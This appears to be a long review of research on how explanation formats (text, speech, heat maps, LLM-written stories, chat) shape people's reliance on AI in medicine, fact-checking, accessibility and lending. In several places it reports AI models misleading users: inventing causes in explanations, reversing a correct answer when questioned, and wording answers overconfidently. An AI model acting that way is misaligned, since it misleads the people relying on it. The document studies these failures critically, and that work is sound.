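Medical training may protect people from persuasive text. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026) compared the public with primary care doctors. Nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI system that gave a prediction alone or with similar images, a heat map or text from a language model.

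In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu said the text gave lay people their largest gain in accuracy, about 13%, when the AI was right. But a persuasive explanation also made them trust the AI when it was wrong. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary from MIT, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the doctors, who did best with the prediction alone. In the X-ray experiment, however, medically trained people did seem to follow wrong advice more often with text. Many of them were students or junior doctors, who may find X-rays harder than a family doctor finds common skin conditions.

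In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), the images were photographs of meals. In each of 20 rounds, 108 lay people chose which of two meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's choice, and again after seeing an explanation or another aid. One group read a short reason, for example that the second meal contained fewer carbohydrates. Another saw the photographs with each food outlined and labelled.

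It is unclear whether the text or the labelled photographs improved accuracy. According to the abstract, the text did, and according to the discussion, the labelled photographs did not. But the results section reports a significant gain for the labelled photographs (p = 0.018) and no significant gain for text (p = 0.673). The researchers may have swapped two labels. Each group had only 18 people, and no group saw the text and the labelled photographs together, so even a corrected version would provide little evidence about combining formats.

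The experiment is more informative about over-reliance before any explanation appears. When participants had chosen correctly and the AI then disagreed, they switched to its wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). Explanations shown after that point have to correct these mistakes as well as prevent new ones.

A participant in another group, which received questions written by the AI, noticed that the system had wrongly identified pizza on one plate. The participant said the mistake "made me want to pick the other one instead". Although the claim was in words, it was as easy to check against the photograph as a misplaced patch of colour. Text may therefore cause less over-reliance when it makes specific claims that people can verify by looking.

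### Specialist radiologists

Kayser and colleagues' results may not apply to radiologists, who read X-rays all day and need the AI's opinion less. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), correct advice with visual explanations significantly improved the accuracy of doctors who were not radiologists, but not that of radiologists. If radiologists take less notice of explanations, the gap between text and the hybrid should be smaller for them.

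Other results suggest that specialists can still benefit from heat maps. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without lesions, was 83.8% when the AI came with heat maps and 79.1% when it did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement apparently came from fewer false alarms.

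Specialists can also over-rely on AI. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), a pilot study of breast X-rays, radiologists made a correct diagnosis 78% of the time after a correct suggestion and an incorrect one 72% of the time after an incorrect suggestion. They often looked at the heat map, sometimes before the suggestion, but it did not prevent these errors. The radiologists who followed GPT-4's wrong lists also relied on AI too much. However, expertise may protect against "persuasive but incorrect rationales", according to a study of ten readers and 100 chest images reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

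A hospital that already shows its radiologists text explanations could reasonably add a heat map or a box, since doctors in training spent almost no extra time on the combination. But it should not expect the same 7-point improvement when the AI's advice is wrong, because none of these experiments tested specialists with text, heat maps and both on the same X-rays.

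## Spoken explanations and users who cannot rely on sight

The doctors in the chest X-ray experiment could compare a sentence or a heat map with the image. A driver has to watch the road, someone on the telephone has no screen, and a blind person cannot see the heat map or the X-ray. Speech can reach all of these users, but researchers have tested it much less than text or graphics. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) compared text, graphics and speech by asking 375 people to judge the credibility of online claims.

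### Claims judged with text, speech or charts

The researchers chose 40 claims that the fact-checking websites Snopes and PolitiFact had investigated, and sorted them into four levels from "not credible" to "credible". One credible claim was that Pepsi had test-marketed a Doritos-flavoured Mountain Dew, and one "not credible" claim was that Coca-Cola was originally green. Each participant rated one claim from each level on a slider from 1 to 100, where each quarter of the scale corresponded to a level.

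Five groups had help from a system that gave its verdict and the reasons for it. The text came from a template. With invented figures and slightly smoother wording, it might read:

> The system believes this claim to be credible. According to web sources, the probability that it is true is 84%. Of the 25 articles considered, 20 support the claim and 5 oppose it. The sources have an average credibility rating of 78%.

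For the speech version, the researchers put the completed text through Mozilla TTS, a free text-to-speech program that turns written words into a synthetic voice. Readers and listeners therefore got exactly the same words. The graphics gave the same figures in three charts:

| Information | Text and speech | Graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, such as "somewhat credible" | First sentence | Not among the charts described |
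| Probability that the claim is true | Percentage | Bar chart |
| Articles for and against | Three counts | Pie chart |
| Average credibility of the sources | Percentage | Bar chart |

Two more groups got the charts with either the text or the speech, and a sixth group had no help at all. The trust scores in the last column come from Robbemond (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted decision-making*, a master's thesis on the same experiment:

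| Format | Claims judged correctly | Average rating of credible claims (76–100 is correct) | Trust score (19–95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 55.6% | 66.7 | 56.3 |
| Graphics with speech | 55.3% | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Graphics with text | 49.6% | 64.1 | 55.9 |
| Text | 47.2% | 64.9 | 56.7 |
| Graphics | 38.6% | 55.2 | 55.5 |
| No help | 34.1% | 44.6 | 57.4 |

Every format except graphics alone did significantly better than no help. Robbemond and colleagues conclude that both text and speech worked better than graphics, but the evidence is stronger for speech. Speech led graphics by 17 percentage points, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Text led graphics by 8.6 points (p of about 0.06 in a simple test), and speech's lead over text is similarly uncertain (p = 0.07). Even these figures are optimistic, because the test treats each person's four answers as if they came from four different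 people.

The experiment also tests whether adding a chart to a written or spoken explanation helps people, a question the news-article experiment left open. The charts added little. Accuracy was 2.4 points higher with graphics and text than with text alone, and 0.3 points lower with graphics and speech than with speech alone. Neither difference was significant.

The researchers included graphics with speech because of the modality effect, which predicts that a chart works better with spoken words than with written ones. Graphics with speech scored 5.7 points higher than graphics with text, though this could easily be chance. Speech alone did just as well, so the result can't be due to listeners having their eyes free to study the chart.

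### Accuracy or agreement

These percentages are hard to interpret because the system was always right. The researchers gave each claim figures that matched its level, so anyone who set the slider to the stated probability would have judged every claim correctly without thinking. The experiment can't distinguish people who judged the claims well from people who followed the system.

Some of the claims make this problem worse. One "somewhat credible" claim was that Disney had added a content warning to *The Muppet Show* on its streaming service. Disney did add one in 2021, but a participant who remembered this and set the slider to 100 would have been marked wrong, while one who knew nothing and copied the system would have been marked right.

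Accuracy across all groups rose from 35.5% on the first claim to 63.2% on the fourth. Participants received no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn how to judge claims better. They may instead have become more willing to go along with the system. The thesis reports that people without help moved towards the system's ratings less than the others did.

The group with no help did not see the system's verdict either, as Robbemond and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison measures the combined effect of a verdict and its explanation. A group that heard only "The system believes this claim to be credible" might have done as well as those who heard the full message.

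The missing verdict could also explain why graphics did badly. As the paper describes them, the charts show the probability, the article counts and the source rating, but not the words "credible" or "not credible". People who saw only the charts may have had to work out the system's conclusion themselves. But this would not have been difficult for anyone who understood the probability bar, which showed almost exactly where to put the slider. A fairer test would include the verdict above the charts.

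The help made the most difference for true claims that sounded false. Without it, people rated credible claims 44.6 on average, on the sceptical side of the scale. For claims at the lowest level, no two groups differed significantly, probably because many people already doubted them.

Neither trust nor engagement with the task differed significantly between the groups. The trust scores are not very informative, since people who had never seen the system's verdicts gave it the second-highest score. All six averages are close to 57, the score for choosing the middle answer to every question. Robbemond and colleagues nevertheless write that speech increased trust, which their own tests do not support.

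A hospital or bank would need to know what happens when a spoken explanation is wrong. The X-ray experiment found signs that written text makes doctors accept more bad advice, and speech might do the same. An experiment in which the system never makes a mistake can't show whether it does.

### A voice with a face

A virtual agent is a computer-generated character that talks to the user. One experiment tested whether such a character, called Gloria, would make people trust a speech recogniser. Each of the 60 participants said ten English words into a microphone. Two of the ten, "core" and "eleven", were not among the 35 words the recogniser had learned, so it was certain to get them wrong.

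After each word, everyone saw the system's guess and a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time from left to right and pitch from bottom to top. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, coloured the parts that supported the guess green and the parts that counted against it red. One group of 15 people saw only this. Three other groups of 15 also received comments from Gloria, such as how sure the system was and which sound in the word had mattered most. One group read the comments, another heard them, and the third heard them from an animated figure that moved its lips and gestured.

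| Version | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 4.48 |
| Picture and written comments | 4.89 |
| Picture and spoken comments | 5.12 |
| Picture and speaking figure | 5.42 |

Trust rose at each step, and the overall trend was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that speech increased trust compared with text, and that the visible figure increased it further. But a trend across four groups can be significant even if neighbouring groups don't differ. Speech scored only 0.23 points above text, and with 15 people in each group, a gap of that size would often appear by chance. The difference between the picture alone and the speaking figure is much more convincing, though the speaking figure adds comments, a voice and a body at once.

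Gloria did not significantly change how people rated the coloured spectrograms, and no group's average rating was above 5 out of 7. Some participants said that her pointing gestures drew their attention to the right place, and many wanted to ask her questions. The experiment did not test whether participants understood the spectrograms or could predict the recogniser's mistakes. The extra trust may therefore have been unjustified, because a friendly face could make a poor recogniser seem better than it is.

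### When the eyes are busy

Participants in both experiments sat at a screen with nothing else to do, so the experiments were a poor test of speech's main advantage, which is that people can take it in while busy with something else. In the crowded, fast-paced game described earlier, which is closer to the conditions that favour speech, several players overlooked the written explanations but everyone heard the spoken ones.

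Robbemond and colleagues describe earlier work by Yujia Cao and co-workers in which people played crisis managers after an earthquake, telling rescue workers where the victims were while a lot of information arrived at once. Text combined with speech worked best. According to the thesis, reaction times did not differ significantly between formats in an easier part of the task with less information. Format may matter more when people are overloaded.

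The same researchers point to a 2010 overview by Cao of information systems in cars. Drivers who received information in more than one format drove better, reacted faster and found the task less demanding. This finding covers in-car messages in general, and an explanation takes more thought than a warning. "Turn left" requires an action, while "I slowed down because the van ahead may pull out" also requires the driver to judge whether the car's reason is sound, and the van may have moved before the sentence ends. A short tone or two words before the car brakes, with the full reason available afterwards, might suit drivers better, but the overview doesn't test this idea.

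### A comparison without listeners

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability* takes a mathematical approach. It treats an explanation as a message sent from the model to the user and measures how much of the message survives:

retention = (H(A) − H(A|U)) / H(A)

A stands for the feature contributions and U for what the user has understood. H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. If four factors are equally likely to be the main reason for a loan decision, the uncertainty is two bits. If the explanation leaves the applicant unsure between two of them, one bit remains, and the retention is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

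The framework then calculates "comprehension efficiency" by dividing retention by the mental load of the explanation, which rises with its length and complexity. A second measure, trust calibration error, is the average gap between how much users trust the system and how likely it is to be right. If users trust a system at 90% and it is right 70% of the time, the error is 20 percentage points.

One study used a computer simulation, with no human subjects, to compare brief, detailed and analogy-based explanations, each as text and as voice, for invented decisions in finance and genetics. Across 360 simulated data points, text had higher comprehension efficiency and voice had lower trust calibration error. The simulation used assumed values for how tiring each format is and how much people trust it, so the results mainly reflect those assumptions.

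It is also hard to follow the paper's assumption that voice will produce mild over-trust by raising trust without making the system more accurate. Extra trust reduces the calibration error only for people who trusted the system too little to begin with, and increases it for anyone whose trust was already high enough. Researchers would have to measure listeners' trust before and after an explanation to find out which case is more common.

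### Why numbers are hard to listen to

The simulation does reflect two real limits of speech. As with the spoken loan explanation, listeners have to remember the numbers and can't skim to the part that matters. The message about an online claim contains five figures and takes roughly 20 seconds to say at an ordinary pace. A listener who wants only the credibility of the sources has to wait for the last sentence. To compare that figure with the probability of the claim, they have to remember the probability from the second sentence or replay the recording.

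In the thesis, the two groups with speech took significantly longer than the others, although the length of the recordings accounted for the difference. A delay of 20 seconds hardly matters for four claims, but it would matter for a doctor with 80 X-rays. Longer explanations soon become impractical to read aloud. CourseMapper's detailed text, for example, could list 90 percentages for a single video. Reading them out would take several minutes, and the student would remember almost none of them.

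A spoken explanation therefore needs its own, shorter script. For the cancer calculator, the spoken version could give the risk as "about one in three" with the two main reasons, then offer to go through the other factors.

Speech is slow, which can also help. Most people in the student drop-out experiment did not read the explanations closely, and a recording is harder to skip by accident than those explanations were. That may be why speech did slightly better than text with the online claims, if the difference is real.

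### What a screen reader makes of a chart or heat map

A screen reader is a program that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a braille display, a device with pins that rise to form letters. It can read a written explanation without extra work by the designer, but it generally can't interpret a chart or other image. If the designer has attached alternative text, a written description of the image, the screen reader speaks that. If not, the user may hear only that there is an image.

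Robbemond and colleagues say they designed their charts with accessibility in mind, meaning that they used colours colour-blind people can tell apart. They drew the charts with ChartJS, a software library that displays them as pictures. A screen reader cannot describe these pictures to a user unless a programmer adds a description.

A designer could offer a blind applicant several substitutes for the invented loan chart. One is alternative text, such as "Bar chart. Missed payments raise your risk by 25 points, short employment raises it by 10, and savings lower it by 7." This repeats the text explanation, and the applicant has to listen to it from start to finish. A properly labelled table has the same numbers, but the applicant can move from cell to cell and hear the row heading with each figure. They can return to the 25 without replaying the rest, so they have less to remember.

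Explanations could also use sonification, which turns data into non-speech sound, for example by playing a higher note for a larger contribution. Two notes could immediately show that missed payments matter much more than short employment, as two bars do for someone who can see them. But the notes don't name the factors or give exact values, so the applicant would still need words. *A Survey of Accessible Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) calls for sound narratives, spoken descriptions and explanations that work with screen readers. These are goals for future work, so they don't show which kind of sound people would understand.

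Heat maps are harder to replace with speech. Choudhury (2026), in *The Perceptual Gap*, notes that words can describe charts of feature contributions effectively, whereas a heat map refers to an image that the user can't see. "The model relied most on the lower right of the picture" can be accurate, but it is little use to a blind user who doesn't know what is there and, unlike a sighted doctor, can't check the location against the image.

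Choudhury suggests combining heat maps with tools that break a photograph into objects the user can explore one at a time. A description could then say that the model recognised a can of beans mostly from its label. The user could check the can's shape by touch, but not its colour. Choudhury argues that designers should find out which parts of a description people can verify with their other senses, and notes that this depends on the setting. A blind person may know what is behind them in their own kitchen but not in an unfamiliar street.

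An explanation in words can be presented as print, speech or braille. A deaf person can read the same explanation that a blind person hears, and a person who is both deaf and blind can read it with a braille display. Writing the explanation as text first therefore allows more formats than starting with a chart or a recording.

### How blind people check an AI's answers

Researchers have rarely asked blind people about AI explanations. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 papers that tested AI explanations with users. Only three discussed accessibility, mostly colour blindness, and only one included participants who reported any visual impairment. Choudhury searched four leading publications on accessibility and human-computer interaction, along with other sources, and found only ten relevant papers.

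Peixoto and colleagues also built a prototype that explains recommendations for managing city traffic. They developed it around Caroline, a fictional traffic manager they created with the Canadian National Institute for the Blind, and tried it in a design session with people who had experience of sight loss. Their preliminary finding is that simplified explanations were easier to understand without sight than detailed ones. One session is not enough to establish this, and simpler explanations also leave out content.

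*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what blind users want. It draws on interviews with six Americans, all of whom used screen readers and had tried AI tools, including apps that describe photographs. The interviewers discussed two situations, identifying an object and getting help with a decision, and asked about explanations given as details, rules, comparisons and conversation.

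Participants strongly preferred conversation. One complained that the apps described a whole scene when she wanted to know about a single item. Another wanted a short description first, with the option to hear more. Szymanski and colleagues proposed the same approach, called progressive disclosure, for people in chronic pain. Progressive disclosure suits speech particularly well because listeners can't skip the parts they don't need.

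Conversation is a less reliable way to check facts. One participant said that when they asked an AI whether a shirt was really red, it changed its answer to maroon. Sakib and colleagues see such questions as a way to contest the system's output. But an AI may change a correct answer just because someone questions it, and a blind person can't tell from the reply which colour was right.

Some of the other checks participants described are stronger. One participant scanned the barcode on a can before asking the AI what it was, and believed the answer if both results were beans. The barcode is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the AI's reading of the photograph. Another took three or four pictures from different angles and trusted an answer that came up three times. This guards against a bad angle, but the model may misread the label every time. For money or important documents, one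 participant would call a human volunteer instead of relying on the AI.

People also blamed themselves when the AI failed. "It's garbage in, garbage out," said one, who assumed that the lighting or the distance had been wrong. Sometimes that is true, but a user who always blames the photograph will never learn that the model is unreliable. Sakib and colleagues recommend explanations that distinguish a poor photograph from a failure of the model. For example, an explanation could be that the picture is too dark to read, or that the picture is clear but the system doesn't recognise the object. The single confidence score that many apps give doesn't make this distinction. Choudhury reports that blind users in earlier interviews also found such scores inadequate.

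These findings come from only six interviews, with no test of comprehension, so they describe preferences and habits. Nobody has shown that a conversation leaves blind users better informed than a well-organised table would. The case for letting them question the system is strongest when it acts on their behalf, as AI agents now do. Someone who can see the screen may notice an agent entering the wrong date on a form, but a screen-reader user may not find out until the form has been submitted, when taking more photographs or calling a volunteer would be too late. Sakib and colleagues therefore want agents to explain each step and ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

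## Explanations written by language models

The blind people whom Sakib and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations they could question, which a template can't offer. A language model can answer follow-up questions and reword or shorten an explanation, but it can also add a reason that didn't come from any calculation.

### From contributions to prose

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, describe a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o both to write explanations and to check them:

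1. A SHAP program computes the feature contributions, and the software keeps the largest ones.
2. The software lists each feature's name, value and contribution in order of size. It adds a note on how to read the list and a sentence on what the model predicts.
3. GPT-4o turns the list into a short piece of prose, which researchers call a narrative or story. The designer can supply a few examples of the desired style.
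4. A separate request to GPT-4o compares the story with the list and scores it. If the score is too low, the system can show the user a chart instead.

For the invented loan applicant, a faulty first draft might read:

> Your estimated risk of default is 48%, compared with an average of 20%. You missed payments because your new job pays less than your old one, and this raised the estimate by 25 points. Your short time in the job added 10 points, and your savings took off 7.

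Checking the draft against the list gives these results:

| Check | In the list | In the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | +, +, − | "raised", "added", "took off" | Match |
| Ranking | Missed payments, short employment, savings | Same order | Match |
| Numbers | 48, 20, 25, 10, 7 | Same numbers | Match |
| Other claims | Nothing about pay | The new job pays less | No support |

A program that compared only signs, ranks and numbers would approve this draft. The applicant would believe the bank had looked at their salary, and might waste an appeal proving that their pay had gone up. Deleting the cause corrects it: "Your missed payments raised the estimate by 25 points."

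Assumptions that a language model adds to an explanation are hard to detect automatically. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes measures for comparing stories with SHAP values, but these values can't confirm or refute an added assumption. For such assumptions, the paper explores indirect measures such as perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. An invented claim that low pay caused someone's missed payments might not stand out on such a measure, because low pay often leads to missed payments.

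Published examples contain mistakes too. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) includes a story that GPT-4 wrote about a rejected loan applicant. In the story, the applicant lives in "their own house", although the table above it lists him as a renter.

Zytek and colleagues tested their accuracy checker on 50 stories that people had marked as accurate or inaccurate. It agreed with them 96% of the time, accepting one of the 16 inaccurate stories and rejecting one of the 34 accurate ones. This figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers had adjusted the checker's instructions on the same 50 stories until agreement reached at least 95%. The inaccurate stories contained only wrong values or wrong directions, so the test did not show whether the checker would notice an invented cause.

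Style examples made the stories more natural and concise but less accurate. The average accuracy score fell from 4 out of 4 without examples to 3.1 with five handwritten examples. The checker may have caused part of the drop, because some examples used phrases such as "the larger file size" and the checker had no information about typical file sizes to verify the comparison. But the model that wrote the stories had no such information either, so any comparison it made of this kind was a guess.

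Some newer systems use several AI agents to produce a narrative explanation. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes one with four agents. More checking helps only if it includes a check for claims that have no source.

### When a model explains its own answer

If the bank instead asks a chatbot to estimate the applicant's risk and explain the estimate, the same model produces both the number and the reason, and the bank has no separate list of contributions to check the reason against. The text in the chest X-ray experiment had a similar weakness.

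Researchers therefore test such self-explanations indirectly, by changing the input and seeing how the answer changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. A model might conclude that Jordan is generous. If adding the word "secretly" makes it conclude that Jordan wants to take the credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word, which changed the answer, rather than Jordan's generosity.

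*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its own predictions. The model generates an explanation the same way as any other text, without access to a record of how it made the prediction. Asking for an explanation can change the answer. Models also sometimes generate invented facts or answers that users want to hear.

Recent tests are more encouraging than these arguments. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model answers a question, for example about a patient's heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model uses the explanation to predict how the first would answer a related question. The explanations made these predictions more accurate for every model tested. The paper also concludes that self-explanations contain information about a model that an outside observer could not obtain, which is evidence against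 the view that they are only plausible text.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to make small edits to a text that would change their answers, then checked whether the answers changed. Larger models succeeded much more often (the correlation between size and success was 0.87).

An explanation can pass these tests and still be incomplete. If a model relied mostly on missed payments and slightly on the applicant's postcode, an explanation that mentioned only the payments would let a reader predict most of the model's other answers, but the applicant would not learn that the postcode mattered. A bank that needs reasons it can check would do better to make the prediction with a separate model and use the language model only to word the explanation.

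### Stories compared with charts

Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* presents SHAPRap, a prototype that combines charts with template text. Sixteen people played private lenders considering loan requests. A table showed each request as a row, with red cells for facts that raised the estimated risk and green cells for facts that lowered it. Box plots showed how much each fact had contributed to earlier predictions, and pointing at a cell or plot brought up a sentence that explained it.

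After 10 to 15 minutes of exploring, 11 people said they understood at least which features mattered most. Only six of these 11 did better than random guessing when predicting the model's estimates for six loan requests in a quiz. Everyone had the same version, so the study can't show what the text contributed. One participant found the graph "quite difficult to understand on its own". Another asked for a summary of each loan request, because the pop-up sentences explained only one item at a time.

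A language model can write that summary. Martens and colleagues tested whether it helps by asking 68 people four questions about credit decisions, once with a GPT-4 story and once with a SHAP plot:

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
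| Which statement matches the story or plot? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you approve the loan? (share who agreed with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. This is better evidence than ratings, but the test favoured the stories. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, so people could answer the first question by finding the option that resembled the summary. The second question has a deeper problem, because people can't answer it from SHAP values, just as they couldn't answer the similar question in the house-price quiz from them.

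Each question also concerned a different applicant, so some of the gap could come from easier cases. The researchers used force plots in their survey of data scientists, and Collaris and colleagues found these harder to read than bar charts. If the comprehension test also used force plots, a plain bar chart might have narrowed the gap with the stories.

In another of the team's surveys, 66 members of the public found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time. But they had not seen the SHAP values, so they couldn't notice where a story departed from those values. The 36 data scientists, who had seen the values, were less impressed. Only 38.9% said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, although 83.3% would use the stories for a general audience. Five complained that the stories contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

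Other comparisons also rely on ratings. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026), people found stories more accessible and coherent than SHAP plots. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which 56 people rated a language model's explanations clearer and easier to use than LIME's.

### Better prose without better decisions

Understanding a story better does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, and its explanations were not based on SHAP values.

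No explanation style significantly changed the accuracy of people's decisions. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than the prediction alone did (p = 0.03), and further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly raise reliance, perhaps because people found them overdone. They also made people slower to answer, even though the timer started only after the full text appeared.

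Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested stories that used SHAP values to explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. The readers were language models. In one task, they judged how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the story. The stories did not improve accuracy in the other four tasks either, and in one of them they seemed to make the readers worse at spotting unreliable forecasts.

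People might gain more from prose than these language models did, because the models can read a table of numbers without help. Lukassen and colleagues report that stories inflate confidence, but in the task about forecast errors, adding the story raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not significant.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared text explanations with highlighted words. They asked 136 people questions about short passages, with help from an AI that was right half the time. Some explanations were saliency maps, which in this study were highlights on the most important words, made by people or computed by software. The others were text written by people or by ChatGPT.

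Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the computed ones. They also trusted passages that people had copied or paraphrased from the source more than ChatGPT's explanations. But participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations tended to do worse on the questions. Scores were highest with the lowest-rated highlights, although the differences in scores between formats were not significant overall. Suspicion helps when half of the system's answers are wrong, so the relationship could be weaker, or even reversed, with a more accurate system.

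### Chat compared with a dashboard

A chat lets each person ask for what they want to know, unlike a story, which gives every reader the same facts. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) compared two ways of exploring an explanation, through a dashboard and through conversation. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

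One group received the advice without an explanation. The other four could explore the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP charts, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different applicant details, but each group used a different interface. One used a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation, and another used a scripted chat with buttons and menus. A third used a scripted chat that also highlighted the three features the participant had called most important. The last group could type questions for GPT-4 to answer.

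| Version | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 |
| Scripted chat based on the user's criteria | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. All four kinds of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI disagreed, and this effect was significantly larger with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard. The percentages are rough because each person received only about three pieces of wrong advice. People spent almost three times as long with the GPT-4 chat as with the advice alone, but their accuracy barely improved.

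The paper's tests don't support the claim in its abstract that chat improves understanding. Questionnaire scores for understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the others on what He and colleagues call objective feature understanding. This measure compares the three features participants said most influenced their own decisions with the SHAP ranking. It therefore shows whether people used the same reasons as the AI, so someone who understood those reasons but rejected them would score badly.

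He et al. suspect that the cause is an illusion of understanding, which fluent answers might strengthen. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. They added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their original plan, so its results need to be replicated.

### Length and confident wording

A language model can easily write a longer explanation than is needed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that 301 participants read answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was right.

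The researchers measured how often people rated a right answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59 or 60%, while the models' own internal probabilities scored 75 to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

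In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not make them better at picking out the right answers (54%, against 57% with the briefest versions). People were also much less confident after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure".

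One remedy is to choose wording that matches the model's internal probability. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of doing this by keeping only the cases in which the wording and the probability already matched. In those cases, people's confidence followed the model's accuracy more closely. Their own answers did not become more accurate, though, because most people knew too little to replace an answer they doubted. A loan applicant who knows their own payment history is better placed to use a warning that the model is unsure.

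Confident wording has similar effects in other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time on average. The risk of being misled is that rate multiplied by how often a model is confidently wrong. The paper's estimate of this risk is nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model.

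Small differences in length may not matter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), references to the user's background made answers 21 words longer, but length did not predict how persuasive they were. The long and short explanations from GPT-3.5 differed by about 80 words.

Adding sources is another possible remedy. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones, and that inconsistencies within an explanation also alerted people to errors. In the experiment with 46 physicians described earlier, however, participants resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation. A source probably helps only if people open it and it contains enough to expose the mistake, and otherwise makes a wrong answer look better researched.

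### Letting the explanation adapt to the reader

Language models can easily rewrite an explanation, so each person could have their own version. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten design principles for such explanations. The researchers observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, who had different qualifications and language backgrounds, and interviewed six AI experts. Care workers sometimes need an explanation to finish a task and sometimes want to learn from it, so the researchers argue that explanations should adapt to the person and the situation. They illustrate their principles with five mock-up screens but don't test whether people understand the resulting explanations better.

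The researchers also argue that users need an answer to "Why does this make sense?" more than to "How did the algorithm decide?" For example, a nurse may learn much more from a sentence about how weak kidneys affect the right dose of a drug than from a score of +0.15 for kidney function. This is risky because a language model can make almost any recommendation sound sensible. The invented cause in the loan draft made the estimate easier to understand, but it was false. An explanation that adds medical knowledge should separate it from what the model calculated, so that the nurse can check each part.

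User ratings give some support for adapting explanations to users' expertise. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared a SHAP chart alone, the chart with generic text, and the chart with text written for the user's context. Lay users felt they understood more with each successive version, while experts saw little difference between the two kinds of text. *ContextualSHAP* concludes that the combination "substantially improved comprehension", but it measured only perceived understanding.

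The loan experiment by He and colleagues is the only study here that tested the effect of adaptation on decisions. The chat that used each participant's own criteria did not significantly improve trust or appropriate reliance compared with the ordinary scripted chat. Personality also seems an unpromising basis for adaptation. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave 288 people different kinds of explanation for loan decisions. They found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with a high need for cognition and those with a low one.

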